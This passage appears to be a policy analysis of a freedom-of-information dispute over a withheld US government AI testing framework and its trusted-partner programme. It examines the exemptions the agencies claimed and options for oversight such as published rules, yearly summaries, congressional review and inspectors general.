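On September 15, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, documents naming trusted partners, the terms companies accept when they join Gold Eagle, and the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none.

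The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the information despite an agreement in September. The group's lead lawyer had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a schedule. If the parties agreed only on a schedule, the government could meet it and still withhold every page. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

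### The October 30 index

With its refusal, the government sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives these details:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
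| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. The government says that releasing the records could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, and with the June 2026 order, which calls for only the benchmarking process to be classified. Officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow if a senior official takes responsibility, but by then people from several companies had reviewed it.

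Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also covers information about defences against cyber threats. Officials could argue that early access to a model is a defensive measure and that the partners' names therefore deserve protection. The argument is weaker for the framework, which the government wrote itself.

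Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government has a good case for using it to withhold the partners' names. It says the names came from developers' customer lists, which are a standard example of a commercial secret. The case is weaker for any partner that has announced its own early access.

Exemption 5 protects certain internal documents, including legal advice, communications with the president and discussions before a decision. The draft order fits the exemption well, but the framework doesn't, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use the protection for internal discussion to hide policies they have adopted. The protection for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a judge in the same Washington court refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development and ordered the directive's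 release. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a separate request for the framework and argued that the agencies involved have no executive privilege, according to Mitchell.

The index is informative even though the records are secret. The 28 messages span twelve weeks, an average of one every three days, so clearing partners had become routine work for the government. The government cited only the draft order for the legal authority behind both the framework and Gold Eagle. The draft is dated nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If a fuller legal analysis exists, these four agencies either didn't find it or don't have it. The index also lists no record of Gold Eagle's terms for companies, so the terms may not exist in writing.

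The government's least convincing claim is that it can't separate any releasable information from the rest. It could black out the partners' names and still show the date of each message and the number of organisations cleared. Documents published by U.S. Courts show that agencies in another case in the same court first withheld 36 records completely, then processed them again and released eight in full and 28 in part.

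A judge would review the government's decision afresh, and the agencies would have to justify it. Courts read the exemptions narrowly, as a Colorado decision published by U.S. Courts explains. But judges usually defer to officials about what would endanger national security, so the exemption for classified information may be the hardest for Protect Democracy to overcome.

### What the case for secrecy covers

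Developers could game a test if they knew the questions, and attackers could exploit any unfixed flaws they learned about. Foreign spies could use a list of trusted partners to find out which organisations had access to a powerful unreleased model, and competitors could use it to identify a developer's best customers.

These dangers justify keeping some information secret, often for a limited time:

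| Information | Harm from publishing it | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and methods | Developers could prepare for the test; attackers could copy the methods | Which dangers the tests cover |
| Unfixed software flaws | Attackers could use them | The fix, when it is ready |
| Test results for an unreleased model | They could reveal a company's plans | A summary after release |
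| Names of trusted partners | Spies could target them; rivals could approach them | Selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry |
| Deadlines, definitions, appeals and legal basis | Little, except where a definition reveals a secret threshold | Nearly all of it |

The risk that companies will game the review is a particularly weak reason to hide the whole framework. The companies with the most to gain from doing so attended the briefing in August, so secrecy mainly keeps the framework from people who have no model to submit.

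Officials are reasonably concerned that the framework might change, but they could easily deal with this by publishing a dated version and replacing it when they revise it. Companies already have to follow the current version, even if it is temporary.

### Public rules and secret tests

The easiest remedy would be to publish the rules and keep the tests secret. The US government already does this with software flaws it discovers. In 2017, the White House published the criteria officials use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, and named the agencies that decide. The individual decisions stay secret. The NSA takes part in that process, so its involvement in reviewing AI models is not a sufficient reason to hide the rules.

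Public rules would let a hospital see whether it could become a trusted partner and let a small developer plan for a review. Outsiders would also need some information about results to tell whether officials followed the rules.

### Delayed reports and yearly summaries

CAISI could publish a summary of each evaluation after the model's release, once the developer has fixed any serious flaws. A summary can be useful without revealing secrets. For example, UK AISI's report on Mythos contained no method that attackers could copy.

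ABC News compared AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the US government publishes. Bank stress tests are a closer comparison, because banks, like AI developers, can game their tests. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how the largest banks would cope with a severe recession. It publishes the recession scenario beforehand and each bank's results afterward. For years it kept important details of its calculations secret so that banks couldn't arrange their assets to suit the test, but investors could still see from the results which banks had done badly.

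The banks disliked this, because the results affect how much capital they must hold and they couldn't check the calculations. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models. Developers may make similar demands if a poor score on a secret benchmark delays their releases. An independent check of the benchmark, for example by the federally funded centers that Liu proposed, might satisfy them without exposing the questions.

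Starting in 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of incident reports, giving the public an official count that doesn't depend on companies' announcements. The attorney general must produce similar summaries of whistleblowers' reports.

But these summaries may contain very little. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify as an incident, so the first report could accurately list no incidents for 2026. Because there are only a few large frontier developers, the state may have to leave out details that would identify one of them. The summaries will show what companies reported, but not necessarily what officials did about it.

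A yearly federal summary could deal with that last problem. It might give the number of models reviewed, the average length of a review, and how many partners developers proposed and officials refused. If officials approved 295 of 300 proposed partners, they would probably be doing little to choose who gets a model, whereas 150 approvals would give people good reason to ask about the other 150. Totals wouldn't reveal political favouritism, but a breakdown by industry and reason for refusal would help someone with access to the names decide where to look.

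### Congress and inspectors general

Members of congressional committees could examine the names and the classified results in private. This is the best way to check the parts officials can't publish, and Congress can also change the law or cut off funding. Such a review depends on members having the time and expert staff to read the material, and on officials telling them it exists.

Committee members also can't tell voters what they find if it is classified. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but he couldn't explain further. The public found out only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013 showing that the government was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Reporting to a committee holds a government to account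 better if the law also requires a public version of the report.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, could check whether officials treated similar companies alike. They can read internal emails, and they often publish their findings. The NSA, Treasury, Commerce Department and Homeland Security Department each have an inspector general. But the Executive Office of the President has none, and it includes the National Cyber Director's office, which receives developers' customer lists. Congress would have to create one or let another agency's inspector general examine the Director's office. Inspectors general also need protection from dismissal, since President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025.

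### The limits of court review

Courts can force an unwilling administration to release records, which is valuable when legislators belong to the president's party and don't want to ask questions. Judges have sometimes set deadlines so that records would arrive in time for a public debate. In 2006, for example, a judge ordered the Justice Department to speed up its response to a request about warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on the subject. An agency under such an order must respond by the deadline, but it can still respond with a list of exemptions, as the government did in October.

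Records requests are also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and that their backlog reached an all-time high. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from limited to general release in 13 days. A court can therefore help people understand a decision about a model long after it was made, but will seldom help a company that wanted to be among the model's first users.

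The same Act also requires agencies to publish their general policies and rules of procedure without waiting for a request. The government could argue that the Act's exemptions apply here too, or that a voluntary framework isn't a rule. Congress could settle the question by requiring officials to publish the procedure before they review another model.
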